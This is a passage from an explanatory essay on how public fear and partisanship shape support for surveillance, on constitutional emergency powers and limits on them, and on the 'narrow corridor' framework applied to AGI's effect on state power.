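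Trust often depends on who is in power. In 2006, under President Bush, 75 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats told Pew that the NSA's surveillance was acceptable. By June 2013, under President Obama, the figures were 52 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats. The two questions described different programmes, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the reversal is hard to explain without the change of president. Section 702 lost its support in a similar way in 2026, when many Democrats refused to trust President Trump's choice of intelligence chief.

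Surveys alone cannot show that fear causes the support, because people who already favour a strong state may also report more fear. Experiments avoid this problem by frightening a randomly chosen group. Keren Snider, Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television news, some of it about cyberattacks on national infrastructure. Those who saw reports of attacks felt more threatened and gave more support to strict cybersecurity rules. Those who saw deadly attacks tended to want the government to warn citizens, while those who saw non-lethal attacks gave more support to government oversight of cybersecurity.

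That result is especially relevant because hacking has already spread to individuals. It also suggests that a frightened public does not always demand surveillance. But the experiment measured what people said shortly after seeing a video, so it provides little evidence about how long the effect would last or what they would vote for.

Public opinion protects minorities less well than it protects the majority. OpenGlobalRights' *Is public opinion an effective constraint on torture?* notes that politicians who called for abusive interrogation of terrorism suspects won support from large parts of the public. Surveillance of everyone might meet more resistance than surveillance of one unpopular group, since it affects the majority too. A government that expects this resistance can present a system covering everyone as one aimed only at an unpopular group.

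### Emergency powers

After a major attack, a government may try to take advantage of public fear before it fades. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, which set out who may declare an emergency, who must approve it, how long it lasts and what extra powers it grants. Legal scholars call these provisions the emergency constitution.

The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were more likely to declare a state of emergency when there were more terrorist incidents, but less likely to do so in an election year, presumably because they expected it to be unpopular. This fits poorly with models such as Dragu and Polborn's, in which an approaching election pushes leaders towards harsher measures. Voters may like to see the government act but dislike emergency measures such as curfews and house searches.

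Declaring a state of emergency generally led to more repression, and countries already under one were more likely to suffer further attacks. The emergencies may have provoked those attacks, or governments may have declared emergencies where more violence was coming.

In separate work on natural disasters, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters of similar severity when the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. They were surprised, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to extend their power. Repression after a flood is harder to excuse because there is no enemy to respond to. But countries that grant their leaders sweeping emergency powers may also be worse at running rescue services.

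One way to limit emergencies is to make each extension harder to pass than the last. The American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring a simple majority of the legislature at first, then 60, 70, and 80 percent for successive extensions. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. An emergency lasts up to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs 60 percent of the members.

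Such rules give a determined minority more power over time, as fear is likely to fade. They would not have stopped France's first extension in November 2015, which the National Assembly approved by 551 votes to 6. They also do little about surveillance, because governments rarely need an emergency to introduce it. France authorised its surveillance algorithms in an ordinary law four months before the Paris attacks. A constitution that strictly limits emergency declarations might even encourage a government to use secret monitoring, which needs no declaration.

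### A state that is strong enough but not too strong

Most of these checks limit what the state can do. But a state too weak to license chemicals or supervise DNA suppliers has fewer alternatives to watching people, and its citizens have less protection from one another.

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and each keeps the other in check. A state that becomes too powerful turns into a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses its people, while one that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect rights. A country stays in the corridor between the two only if society grows stronger as the state does.

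In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They fear AGI could push countries out of the corridor in either direction.

States become despotic by increasing what the political scientist James Scott called legibility, which is how much of society they can measure. A government can regulate only what it can measure, which is why states keep registers of births and require financial reports. AI could make much more of life measurable, for example by analysing camera footage as it arrives instead of after a crime. Governments could then enforce every minor rule. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions.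 Police usually ignore this when people do it, but regulators could see every instance once software did it, and Tesla had to recall the software in 2022.

AI could also weaken the state. Individuals could use it to create false identities, hide money or design financial arrangements that officials cannot follow. Billions of AI agents could generate more activity than any government body could review. Private groups might organise and provide services so well that people stopped seeing the government as legitimate. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between people using AI to make society legible and people using it to stay hidden.

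Proposals include privacy tools, such as structured transparency, and meaningful human oversight of the AI that governments use. These would help a state become more capable without learning everything about its citizens, which is close to what staying in the corridor requires.

The framework is much better at describing the danger than at predicting outcomes. Bullock and colleagues accept that the right balance depends on a country's history, culture and economy, so nobody can say in advance how close a given country is to losing that balance. The framework also fits almost any outcome after the fact, since a new government surveillance system can be read as AI making the state too strong, and a government overwhelmed by private hackers as AI making society too strong.

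A state can increase its capacity without moving towards mass surveillance. The American government's ability to watch people had grown much faster than its ability to regulate what they could buy. It had plenty of money and staff, and it ran one of the world's largest surveillance systems while its fertiliser rule remained unfinished.
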